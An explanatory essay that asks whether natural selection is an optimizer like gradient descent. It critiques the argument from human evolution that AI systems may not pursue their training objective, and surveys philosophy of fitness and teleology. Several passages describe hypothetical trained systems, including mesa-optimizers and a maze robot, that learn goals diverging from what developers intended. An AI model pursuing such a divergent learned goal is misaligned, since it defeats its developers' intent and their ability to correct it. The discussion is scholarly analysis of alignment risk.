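# Natural selection as an optimizer without a specified objective

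## What is being compared, and why does a missing objective matter?

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population when heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Gradient descent is the procedure engineers use to train neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots. A program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) to reduce a score of its errors. Both processes produce complicated things that work, though nobody designs them part by part. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have therefore treated natural selection as a precedent for AI training. Their best-known inference is that, because humans do not aim to spread their genes, AI systems may not pursue what their developers trained them for.

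The precedent is awkward because nobody chose an objective for natural selection, whereas engineers decide before training begins which score gradient descent will lower.

### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must vary in their bodies or behaviour. The variants must differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, which biologists call differential fitness. Fitness must also be heritable, so that the offspring of parents who reproduce well tend to do so too. When all three hold, the variants that reproduce better become more common.

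The peppered moth is the textbook example of natural selection. Most of these moths in England used to be light-coloured, because birds found dark ones easier to spot. Then factories blackened some cities, dark wings became the better camouflage, and dark moths spread. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, a critic of the comparison with AI works through such a case with invented numbers. Suppose each moth that breeds has 300 offspring, and 1 percent of light offspring survive to breed. A light moth then leaves three breeding offspring on average. If a gene for dark wings raises the survival rate to 1.33 percent, a dark moth leaves four. Even this small difference would turn ten moths of each colour into a population almost 90 percent dark within seven generations.

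Without heritability, the change stops. If dark moths were dark only because soot had settled on their wings, birds would still overlook them, but their offspring would start out light, so the next generation would be no darker than the last.

If fitness is simply a count of offspring, the two variants have fitnesses of three and four. A biologist gets the count after the moths have bred. The biologist can also estimate it beforehand, and many philosophers hold that fitness is properly the expected number of offspring, not the actual one, but neither the moths nor the birds use the estimate. When the air became cleaner, the light variant became the fitter one and came to dominate again, without anyone issuing a new instruction.

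### Gradient descent

Training a network involves more paperwork. Consider the task with which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the subject: telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Somebody first collects pictures and labels them. Somebody then writes down a loss function, a formula that scores the network's answers against the labels, with lower scores for better answers. After that, training can start, and each step of it follows one rule:

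new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the parameters in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

A model that multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Its only training example is the input 2 with the right answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large language model adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way.

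Every one of these steps uses the formula. Without it, the program has no gradient and cannot make its first move. People also have to choose the formula. Hanada makes this point about likelihood, the quantity behind several standard loss functions. If a coin lands heads 17 times in 20 throws, the usual method picks the probability of heads that makes this record most likely, which is 0.85. Hanada tells students that no theorem proves likelihood is the right thing to maximize, and that people use it because it seems natural to them.

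An objective, in the strict sense, is a quantity that is defined before a process runs and that the process is meant to raise or lower. A loss function meets this definition. Biologists have defined fitness, but natural selection ran for billions of years before they did, and it does not need the definition to run.

### The argument from evolution

The inference from humans to AI has circulated for years in roughly the following form, which the critic with the moths also sets out before attacking it:

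1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans nevertheless do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They use contraception, for instance.
3. So if developers optimize an AI system for some goal, they should not expect the system to pursue that goal.

Inclusive fitness refines the offspring count. It is an organism's own reproduction, excluding any that results from others' help, plus the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related to it. An aunt who helps raise a nephew can therefore gain inclusive fitness without having children.

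The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives an early and colourful version of the first two steps, noting that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century and that the brain does not check whether sex can lead to conception before making it pleasant. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the technical version. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on some criterion represented inside the system. Gradient descent counts as an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search for a suitable shape was done by a person. Most trained networks may be like the cap, but a network could come to run its own search,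 for example by comparing plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process that produced it the base optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration from another field. Plants resemble the bottle cap because they carry out routines that selection has left in place. Human brains make plans, but they do not choose among them by their effect on the frequency of the person's genes. People can therefore do entirely new things, such as building computers, and things that are very bad for their fitness, such as deciding to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the comparison. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

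Other writers use the comparison to support much stronger claims. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe posted on the forum LessWrong, uses human evolution as the one known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. The later edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, describes fitness as an exact and simple "outer loss function". He argues that it still did not produce minds that pursue it, so a precise loss function offers no protection.

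Yudkowsky adds that human behaviour separated from fitness late, when people became more reflective and a burst of technology, including contraception, disrupted many ancestral conditions at once. On his account, the earlier arrival of farming did not have this effect. He also offers a reason why skills should generalize further than goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which correct it, but nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the loss function on the cases that occur in training and departs from it elsewhere. Human abilities therefore generalized far enough to make Moon landings possible, while human attachment to fitness did not generalize with them.

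The argument reached a general audience in September 2025 through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. In *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another critic calls it the book's main case against alignment by gradient descent, made in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the chapter's central example is taste. Prehistoric humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but the trait that spread was a liking for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses the example of a squirrel that hoards nuts without any idea of winter. To store nuts as a calculated way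 of passing on its genes, a squirrel would need a far more sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to work similarly, strengthening whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, points out that natural selection has to build a brain indirectly, through a genome that holds about 750 megabytes and gains only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly and can absorb far more information. The training environments differ too, since our ancestors had to find mates and keep their place in hunter-gatherer bands, and language models did not. But the authors still describe both processes as optimizers that adjust inner parameters until these yield a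 "required outward behavior". The word "required" fits gradient descent better than natural selection, because engineers do require a behaviour of a network, while it is harder to name anyone or anything that required a behaviour of our ancestors.

### The objection to step 1

The simplest form of the objection is that optimization requires a target, and natural selection had none. The phrase "optimized for" in Step 1 comes from engineering and makes it sound as if there was a target from the start.

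The moth example illustrates the objection. Over two centuries, selection favoured light wings, then dark wings, then light wings again. The critic who uses this example thinks it is more accurate to describe three episodes in which selection favoured a particular colour, with fitness measuring how strongly, than a steady pursuit of fitness. By contrast, engineers who train a network to classify pictures keep the criterion fixed throughout. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist observes that if fitness means whatever selection favoured, then a dairy farmer breeds cows for fitness and not for milk. But people describe the farmer's work by the trait he selects for, which is milk. If we describe natural selection the same way, it favoured humans who mated, hunted, gathered, found allies and avoided disease, and people still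 want to do much of that.

The choice of description matters because step 2 is the claim that there was a target and that humans miss it. If there was no target, humans do not miss anything, and step 3 has no failure to carry over to AI. The moth critic reverses the argument, taking human evolution as weak evidence that an AI system trained on human values would keep pursuing them.

Defenders of the argument know that evolution has no mind. Yudkowsky and Soares put words such as "wanted", "tried" and "trained" in quotation marks when they apply them to nature. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a defender agrees that evolution can't want anything, but denies that this makes the prospect for AI any better. So the dispute is about how much of step 1 still holds when such words are not taken literally.

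### Formula, intention and learned goal

The word "objective" is ambiguous in AI too, where it can refer to three different things. Hubinger and colleagues' example of an agent that learns to move through mazes can illustrate all three with a small addition. Suppose the developers want a robot that can lead people out of a building. They write a formula that awards one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red.

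The formula differs from the intention, since a robot that leads everybody to a broom cupboard still earns its point for reaching a door. The agent may also have learned something that differs from the formula. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same score in training, and the difference appears only in a building with blue doors and a red sofa. Hubinger and colleagues call the mismatch between formula and intention the outer alignment problem, and the mismatch between the formula and a mesa-optimizer's goal the inner alignment problem.

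A learned goal in this sense is a criterion that the system uses internally to select its actions, and a trained network may not have one. If we judged only from the outside, we could assign a goal to anything. For example, we could say that a bottle cap has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap and achieves it perfectly.

| Sense of "objective" | In the maze example | In human evolution |
|---|---|---|
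| Formula | One point for reaching a door | Inclusive fitness, if anything |
| Intention | Lead people out of the building | None |
| Learned goal | Doors, or red things | Children, sex, sweet food, friendship and much else |

Two of the entries for evolution are easy to fill in. Natural selection has no developers and hence no intention, and humans certainly have goals. The argument from evolution compares the first row with the third, so it needs fitness to serve as the formula. There is some basis for this, because biologists can calculate fitness and fitter variants tend to spread. But gradient descent evaluates its formula, or the formula's slope, at every step, whereas moths hatch, breed and get eaten without any such calculation, and the fitness value summarizes the outcome.

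Because the entry in the second row is empty, humans also can't serve as an example of a familiar problem in AI training, where a formula fails to capture what its designers wanted. Evolution had no designer whose wishes the formula could fail to capture.

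## Can a process without a mind have a goal?

In 1857, before he had published anything on natural selection, Charles Darwin sent an outline of his theory to the Harvard botanist Asa Gray, who objected that Darwin was using "natural selection" as the name of an agent. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, Darwin replied that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation" (the wearing away of land), to avoid repeatedly writing out a long formula about slight useful variations that survive and pass to offspring.

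After *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, some readers objected that the term "natural selection" implied a conscious choice by the animals that changed. The zoologist John Edward Gray argued that it could not apply to plants because plants have no will. In the third edition, of 1861, Darwin conceded that the term was, taken literally, a misnomer. (By 1869 he was calling it a "false term", as Darwin Online's comparison of editions shows.) But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although no acid elects the base it combines with, and that nobody complained when an author wrote that gravity rules the planets. He thought everyone understood such expressions, which he called "almost necessary for brevity". By Nature he meant only the combined action of many natural laws.

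Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, complained to Darwin in a letter of 2 July 1866 that many intelligent people could not see that the process works by itself. As recent examples, he cited a mostly friendly article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science*, which argued that selection needs an intelligent chooser who watches constantly and accused Darwin of overlooking this, and the French philosopher Paul Janet, who held that selection needs thought and direction. Wallace blamed Darwin's comparison with animal breeders and his habit of writing about Nature as someone who prefers and seeks things. He recommended Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. He added that "selection" was inaccurate even as a personification, because nature mostly exterminates the worst variants and does not pick out special ones.

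In his reply of 5 July, Darwin praised Spencer's phrase but pointed out that it cannot serve as a noun governing a verb. He also saw some advantage in the term "natural selection" because it linked the process to breeding, and he doubted that anyone could now withdraw it. Still, he added Spencer's phrase to a chapter heading in the fifth edition. The phrase caused its own misunderstandings. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* describes how James Martineau took it to mean the survival of the better, so Spencer had to defend his wording.

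### Literal, metaphorical and as-if readings

Taken literally, a sentence such as "evolution wants organisms to reproduce" means that the process has an aim. Janet's complaint assumes this reading, because he thought selection would need a director and found none in Darwin's account. Other thinkers believed that evolution did have an aim. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought it was heading for what he called the Omega Point, and supporters of orthogenesis thought an inner drive pushed lineages in a set direction. Biologists largely gave up orthogenesis once they understood the genetics of evolution.

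Darwin and Wallace read sentences about evolution wanting something as metaphors. Such a sentence is an abbreviation, and a writer can replace it with a longer statement about variation, survival and inheritance without losing any meaning.

The as-if reading falls between these two. It grants that the process has no aim, but holds that treating it as if it had one lets people predict or summarize things they would otherwise miss. Its best-known advocate was the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Asking what a player who wanted to win would do helps people guess a chess program's next move, even if they know nothing about its code. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Dennett saw no sharp line between real and as-if intentions, and thought the only question was whether the stance helps. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put "wanted"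 in quotation marks, come closest to this reading.

Dennett extended the idea to reasons that nobody ever had, which he called free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food that its foster parents bring. This is a good reason to push the eggs out, but the chick does not know it and neither did its ancestors. Dennett held that the reason still exists for biologists to discover. It can exist because chicks that pushed out eggs ate more and left more descendants, and the reason summarizes a very large number of such cases.

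A sceptic can reply that the history of eating and breeding is then the whole explanation, and that the "reason" is another abbreviation for it. So the dispute between the as-if and metaphorical readings depends on whether goal language captures a pattern that plainer language leaves out.

### Goal-directed organisms and the process that made them

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that organisms pursue goals but evolution does not. A salmon, for example, returns to the stream where it hatched, and a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of oxygen and stops when it has enough. In Mayr's account, a program written chiefly in the genes guides such a process to its endpoint. Because the program exists before the process starts, the explanation does not require a future state to cause a present movement.

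Evolution has no such program. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, said in the podcast interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution* that it would be bad teleology (explanation by purposes) to suppose that natural selection has "an eye on the future". Variants spread according to how well they do in present conditions. Dark moths became common because birds overlooked them at the time, regardless of how long the soot would last.

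Mayr's account of goal-directedness in organisms has held up less well than the contrast he drew between organisms and evolution. Okasha doubts that a genome is a program, because the activity of genes depends heavily on triggers from the environment. He would replace the program with an inner state that represents the endpoint and that the organism can compare with its actual condition. Some animals do work like this, but it is much less clear whether a developing embryo does. Okasha allows that "goal-directed" may be only a label for things that seem alike to people. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne go further and reject the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. These doubts do not support ascribing goals to evolution, which has no candidate for the inner state.

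In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists write as if an agent were at work. They may treat an organism as the agent, as when they describe a cactus as protecting itself with spines, or they may treat selection itself as the agent, as when they write that Mother Nature chose the spines. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha considers the talk about organisms well grounded and the talk about selection prone to overreach.

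Okasha sets a condition for treating an organism as an agent, which he calls unity of purpose. The organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. He takes the idea from human psychology, where we lose our grip on what a person wants if the person's aims conflict too badly. His examples of failure are rather gruesome:

- In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all the sperm bearing a Y. The fly ends up with far fewer working sperm, while the X chromosome gains. The fly's courtship serves the fly, but its sperm loss serves the chromosome.
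- An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging still serves the ant.

A biologist would be wrong to ask what this fly or this ant was trying to achieve. Okasha argues that such conflicts within an organism are the exception, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. An animal's traits usually do work together, and describing the animal as an agent captures this fact, which a list of what each trait does would omit. The as-if reading is therefore more than an abbreviation, at least for organisms.

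Wilson doubts that the condition can draw a firm line. If a single trait with a different history broke the unity, hardly any organism would qualify, and we still treat people as agents even though their aims are often divided. If unity comes in degrees, the condition cannot settle exactly when a biologist should stop using the language. This is a fair complaint about borderline cases, but it does not change the conclusions about the fly and the ant.

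There is less reason to speak of Mother Nature as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha on this, because biologists do not need such talk to make sense of evolution and because it has too often led people to believe that selection pursues a goal. Okasha's own condition, which he applies to organisms and to groups of them, suggests another reason. Selection produced both the fly's courtship and the genes that ruin its sperm, and both the foraging of ants and the fluke's means of getting them eaten. A single agent behind all this would constantly be working against itself, and we could not say what its goal was. Saying that it wants fitness would not help, because it would have to want the fitness of the fly, the chromosome, the ant and the fluke all at once. Whether selection at least maximizes some quantity is a separate, mathematical question.

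Some scholars defend the looser usage. Veit mentions the philosopher Hannah Rubin, who has argued for treating selection as an agent. He also quotes the biologist Andy Gardner, who holds that a concept is justified if it is useful in science, whether or not philosophers find it tidy. Veit accepts this principle but notes that scientists can use a concept that isn't useful.

Two other writers warn against agential thinking more generally. Richard Francis coined the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" in 2004 for the habit of finding reasons and strategies behind every evolved outcome. Peter Godfrey-Smith used the idea in 2009 to criticize talk of genes as agents. He accepts selection and adaptation but objects to picturing evolution as a contest between agents who pursue their own agendas. Both suspect that the appeal of such stories has little to do with their accuracy.

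Some evidence supports this suspicion. Okasha cites psychological studies in which people, from an early age, see purposes where there are none. He also describes *Portia* spiders, which take detours to their prey and lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they look as if they plan the route. If observers can misjudge a spider they can experiment on, they can surely misjudge a process that takes millions of years.

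### A test with four cases

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for marks of goal-directedness that do not require a mind. He thought a goal-directed system reaches the same end from different starting points and corrects for disturbances along the way. But a marble in a bowl does both, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a nudge. Nagel added a further requirement to exclude the marble, but Okasha judges that attempts of this kind have failed because a system's behaviour never determines which goal it has. For example, a salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up, and an observer could not tell this from where it ends up.

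It therefore makes sense to also require a reference state, something that exists apart from the behaviour and that the behaviour can fail to match. The table applies all three requirements to four systems.

| System | Same end from varied starts | Corrects deviations | Separate reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | The setting on the dial |
| River | Yes, the sea | Flows around obstacles | None |
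| Natural selection | Sometimes | Often, while conditions last | None for the process as a whole |
| Gradient descent on a given loss | Often a similarly low loss | Usually | The loss function and the training data |

A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that setting when the heater breaks down, so the cold room is, in a clear sense, a failure. If a dam stops a river, the water collects behind the dam but has not failed at anything.

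Natural selection is harder to classify than a thermostat. Dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar streamlined bodies from very different ancestors, and selection regularly removes harmful mutations. For peppered moths, the colour of tree bark even acts roughly like a thermostat's setting, because birds catch the moths that stand out against the bark. But nobody set that colour, soot changes it, and the comparison covers only one trait of one species. Evolution as a whole has no such setting. Fitness cannot serve as one, because nothing in nature holds a fitness value to compare the variants against.

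For gradient descent, we can reuse the one-parameter model from the previous section. Its training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 6, and *w* approaches 3 whether it starts at 1 or at 10. If somebody changes *w* to 5 halfway through, the next two steps bring it back towards 3, first to 4.2 and then to 3.72. (In large networks, different starts usually lead to different parameters.) The answer 6 and the formula for the loss were both fixed before the first step. If training stops early, at *w* = 1.8, the loss of 5.76 measures how far the model still is from its target.

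### Does gradient descent have a goal?

Some defenders of the argument from evolution reply that gradient descent has no goals either, because it is just arithmetic that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss. On this view, the developers who start a training run are no more relevant than an alien who seeded the Earth with the first replicating molecule would be.

The reply is correct about the update rule. If we change the right answer in the example from 6 to 8, the same rule takes *w* to 4. If we replace the minus sign in the rule with a plus, the first step takes *w* from 1 to 0.2 and the loss rises from 16 to 31.36. The arithmetic is equally valid whether *w* ends at 3 or 4 and whether the loss falls or rises, so without its loss function, gradient descent has no more of a goal than the river does.

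The comparison with the alien is weaker. After the alien supplies a molecule and leaves, how far the molecule's descendants spread depends on climate, food, predators and one another. Developers write the loss function and collect the training examples because they want a certain behaviour, and the program uses that function as its criterion at every step. For the comparison to work, the alien would have to stay and remove, say, every fish that was not blue, generation after generation. That would make the alien a breeder, and nobody denies that breeders have goals.

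The goal in AI training comes from the people who choose the loss, much as a heating system's target of 20 degrees comes from the person who turns the dial. They may choose badly, and the network may learn something other than what they chose. That evolution is mindless is a weak objection to the argument from evolution, because the update rule in training is mindless too. Critics have a stronger objection, which is that someone specified in advance what would count as success in training, while nobody did this for evolution.

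## Is fitness more than a name for whatever survives?

A defender of the argument from evolution might answer that natural selection always had a criterion of success, fitness, even though nobody wrote it down. But if "the fittest" just means whichever organisms survived and bred, nothing that evolves can fail to meet that criterion, and fitness is a result of selection rather than a target.

Philosophers call this difficulty the tautology problem, and people have raised it against Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" from the start. Suppose a biologist says that dark moths replaced light ones in sooty cities because the dark moths were fitter. If "fitter" means only that they left more offspring, the biologist is saying that dark moths left more offspring because they left more offspring. Biologists have invited this complaint by defining fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia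 of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation".

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, once called natural selection "almost tautological". He thought it was untestable but valuable as a "metaphysical research programme", because it raised good questions in many fields and indicated what an acceptable answer would look like. He took part of this back in 1978, in an article excerpted in *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010). He had noticed that Waddington called natural selection a tautology and, in the same place, credited it with enormous explanatory power. These claims conflict, because a tautology explains nothing. Popper still valued the theory as a research programme,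 but he now thought it could be tested. He wrote that severe tests were hard to come by, but that people could watch selection happen in cases like the darkening of moths.

### Fitness as a disposition

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that an organism's fitness is its disposition to survive and leave offspring in a given environment, rather than whether it actually does so. Philosophers now call this the propensity interpretation. Fragility is a similar disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and fragility helps to explain why one glass broke and a sturdier one did not.

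In a well-known thought experiment, lightning kills one of two identical twins who live in the same place and have the same abilities, and the other goes on to have five children. If fitness is the number of actual offspring, the twins' fitnesses are zero and five, although nothing about the survivor accounts for the difference. On the propensity interpretation, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky. Under this interpretation the survivor need not be the fitter of two organisms, so "the fitter organism survived" can be false.

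Brandon also proposed a way to put a number on the disposition. Multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results:

expected fitness = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + …

*Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a recent defence of the propensity interpretation, applies the formula to a wildebeest with a 0.3 probability of having no offspring, 0.2 of having one, 0.3 of having two and 0.2 of having three. Its expected fitness is 1.4, the average number of offspring it would have if it could live its life over and over in the same circumstances.

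Brandon's general principle is that an organism better adapted to an environment than another will probably leave more offspring there. A sceptic may find this nearly as empty as the old slogan, because it resembles saying that fragile glasses tend to break. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober allows that such a principle may be a necessary truth but holds that it can still be part of a causal explanation. Observation could overturn only more specific claims, such as that dark wings help a moth survive on sooty bark.

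Biologists also need such specific knowledge to tell chance from a mistaken estimate. Suppose they have estimated that two variants leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, and the next count comes out at 5 to 5. Either the difference is due to chance or the estimate was wrong. Earlier counts alone can't show which, because chance may have distorted them too. Biologists have to study how the organisms cope with their surroundings, which for moths means examining their wings, the bark they rest on and the birds that eat them.

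### Why the average can pick the wrong winner

Under the propensity interpretation, "the fittest survive" is no longer a tautology, but Brandon's formula for fitness has problems when the number of offspring varies by chance. The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out the mathematics in the 1970s, and Sober's *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) explains what it implies for the definition of fitness.

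Suppose there are two types of annual plant. Type A leaves two offspring every year. Type B leaves one in a bad year and an average of 3.5 in a good year, and good and bad years are equally common. B's expected number of offspring is 2.25 a year, compared with 2 for A, so B is fitter on Brandon's formula. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Over one good and one bad year, A grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and B by only 1 × 3.5 = 3.5.

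The geometric mean is the appropriate average for quantities that are multiplied together. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product, whereas the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is half their sum.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per plant | 2 every year | 1 or 3.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2.25 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | about 1.87 |
| Growth after ten good and ten bad years | about 1,050,000-fold | about 276,000-fold |

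The arithmetic mean still gives the correct expected growth. If a coin toss decides the weather each year, B's expected growth over twenty years is about 11 million-fold, roughly ten times that of A. That average includes a few very lucky runs of weather in which B becomes enormously common. To finish ahead of A, B needs at least twelve good years out of twenty, which happens about one time in four, and over longer periods its chances shrink towards zero. Abrams (2009) draws a general lesson from Gillespie, that a type with fewer expected offspring can have the better chance of long-term success.

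Sober gives a starker case, in which a population of ten has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but there is a seven in eight chance that it has died out.

Luck matters in a different way when it strikes individuals separately. Gillespie imagined a bird whose nests each have a one in ten chance of escaping predators. Whether it lays ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two, it can expect one surviving chick on average. But with one nest the risk of losing everything is 90 percent, and with two it is 81 percent. Selection favours the bird that spreads its eggs, and Gillespie's approximate formula for such cases is

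fitness ≈ average number of offspring − variance ÷ population size

where the variance measures how widely the number of offspring is spread around its average.

This formula includes population size, which is strange. Sober imagines four cows in the corners of a large pasture. Two of them always have two calves, and each of the others flips a coin to have one or three. Each pair's expected total is four calves, but the coin-flippers' expected share of the next generation is only about 48 percent. This disadvantage would shrink in a bigger herd, although the extra cows would not affect how many calves any cow has. Sober concludes that fitness in cases like this is not a propensity of the organism, because it depends partly on population size, which has no influence on what the organism does.

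*Much Ado About 'N'othing* rejects both the variance and the head count. It argues that comparing a type that always leaves two offspring with one that leaves one or three is unfair when growth multiplies, because the geometric mean of one and three is below two. The steady type has no advantage over one that leaves one or four, whose geometric mean is exactly two. The cows produce equal numbers of calves on average, and only their shares differ. Even without reproduction, a share can rise without faster growth. If someone adds one dime and one penny a day to a jar of pennies, the proportion of dimes rises, though the number of dimes grows no faster than the number of pennies.

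The two sides agree on the arithmetic. Sober notes that his conclusion assumes fitness should predict how common a trait will be, and that the ordinary average is enough to predict the expected number of individuals with the trait. His assumption is reasonable, because natural selection is a change in the proportions of traits in a population. But biologists have to decide what fitness should predict before they can say which formula is right.

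### A formula for the infinite long run

Counting offspring is a flawed measure of fitness even when luck plays no part. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile. Counting grandchildren would reveal this effect, but other species have mutations that lead to sterility only dozens of generations later. Offspring counts also ignore timing. If one animal has two young at age five and another has two at age ten, the early breeder may already have four grandchildren when the late one has just finished reproducing.

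Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, argue that such cases refute Brandon's formula and leave the propensity idea intact. Their replacement starts from all the lines of descent that an organism might found, each with its probability:

F = exp [ limit, as *t* → ∞, of (1/*t*) × average of ln(size at time *t*) ]

For a future time *t*, we take the logarithm of the number of descendants in each possible line, average these logarithms weighted by probability, and divide by *t*. We then take the limit as *t* grows without end, and "exp" undoes the logarithm. For the plants, the formula gives 2 for A and about 1.87 for B, which agrees with the geometric mean. It also accounts for sterile great-grandchildren and early breeding. When luck varies little and no effects are delayed beyond one generation, the result is close to Brandon's simple average,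 which explains why the simple average often works.

However, the formula holds only under certain conditions. Every line must always have some chance of surviving, which Pence and Ramsey admit is unrealistic. The environment may fluctuate, but the pattern of fluctuation must never change. Growth must not depend on crowding, and population size must not fluctuate chaotically. Pence and Ramsey concede that these last restrictions keep the formula from being fully general, and point to more elaborate mathematics that relaxes them.

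### Does fitness cause anything?

The philosophers known as statisticalists doubt that better formulas address the real problem. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) distinguish an organism's overall competitive advantage, which is fitness in the everyday sense, from the expected rate at which a type will increase, which is fitness in the equations of population genetics. They compare the second to the expected return on an investment. Profits and dividends make an investment grow, but the expected return is only a forecast of that growth. Denis Walsh, another statisticalist, holds in *Fitness, Probability and Causation* that the distribution of fitness in a population correlates with population change but does not cause it.

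Matthen and Ariew also reject dividing evolutionary change between selection and drift (change by chance), as if these were two forces pushing on a population. They see selection as a statistical trend across many births and deaths. In their example, two animals differ only in eyesight. We might attribute the weak-eyed one's death to selection if it walks off a cliff, and the sharp-eyed one's death to drift if lightning kills it. But when a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, no extra force called chance has acted on it. The same coin and the same way of tossing it explain both that result and the more common result of two heads in four tosses.

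Their opponents, the causalists, reply that the trend has causes and that selection is those causes. Roberta Millstein, whom Pence and Ramsey quote, defines selection as a sampling process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to their reproductive success. Causalists also object that the statistical view makes selection harder to distinguish from drift. And a disposition can be explanatory even if it depends entirely on finer details, as a glass's fragility depends on its molecules. *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* adds that if population size has no place in the definition of fitness, statisticalists lose one of their main arguments, though not their only one.

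Much of this dispute is about what counts as a cause. Both camps can agree that birds ate the light moths because light moths were easier to see. Neither account makes fitness a goal. Fitness could be a disposition without being an aim, just as a glass can be disposed to break without trying to, and a forecast of growth is even less like an aim.

### Definable in advance, but relative to what?

The propensity interpretation gives the argument from evolution some support, because it makes fitness resemble an objective in one respect. A biologist who knows the moths, the birds and the bark can state a variant's fitness before the breeding season starts, and the variant may then do better or worse than expected.

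A biologist can state a trait's fitness only for a particular environment, such as sooty or clean bark for the peppered moth, and no one has specified which environment should count. The biologist also has to choose a time horizon. Sober compares two babies, one more likely to reach 20 and the other more likely to reach 60. Neither is simply healthier, and in the same way one trait can be fitter over a short period and another over a long one. The geneticist J. M. Thoday once proposed defining fitness as the probability of having descendants after a hundred million years. Pence and Ramsey object that any such cut-off is arbitrary, because it includes what happens one year before the deadline and ignores what happens one year after. They use an infinite horizon instead, but this works only if the pattern of environmental change never shifts, and for the peppered moth it shifted twice in two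 centuries.

Because of this, Yudkowsky's description of fitness as an exact and simple loss function is hard to accept without qualification. It may do as an approximation, since the rival formulas give nearly the same ranking in many populations. Where the formulas disagree, as they do about the two plants, biologists choose the one that best predicts what they want to know. Brandon added a correction for variance in 1990, after it became clear that his first formula could rank the wrong type higher. Training instead adjusts the model to reduce the loss. When the one-parameter model from the first section stops short of *w* = 3, nobody rewrites the loss function to match where it stopped.

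## Does natural selection maximize anything?

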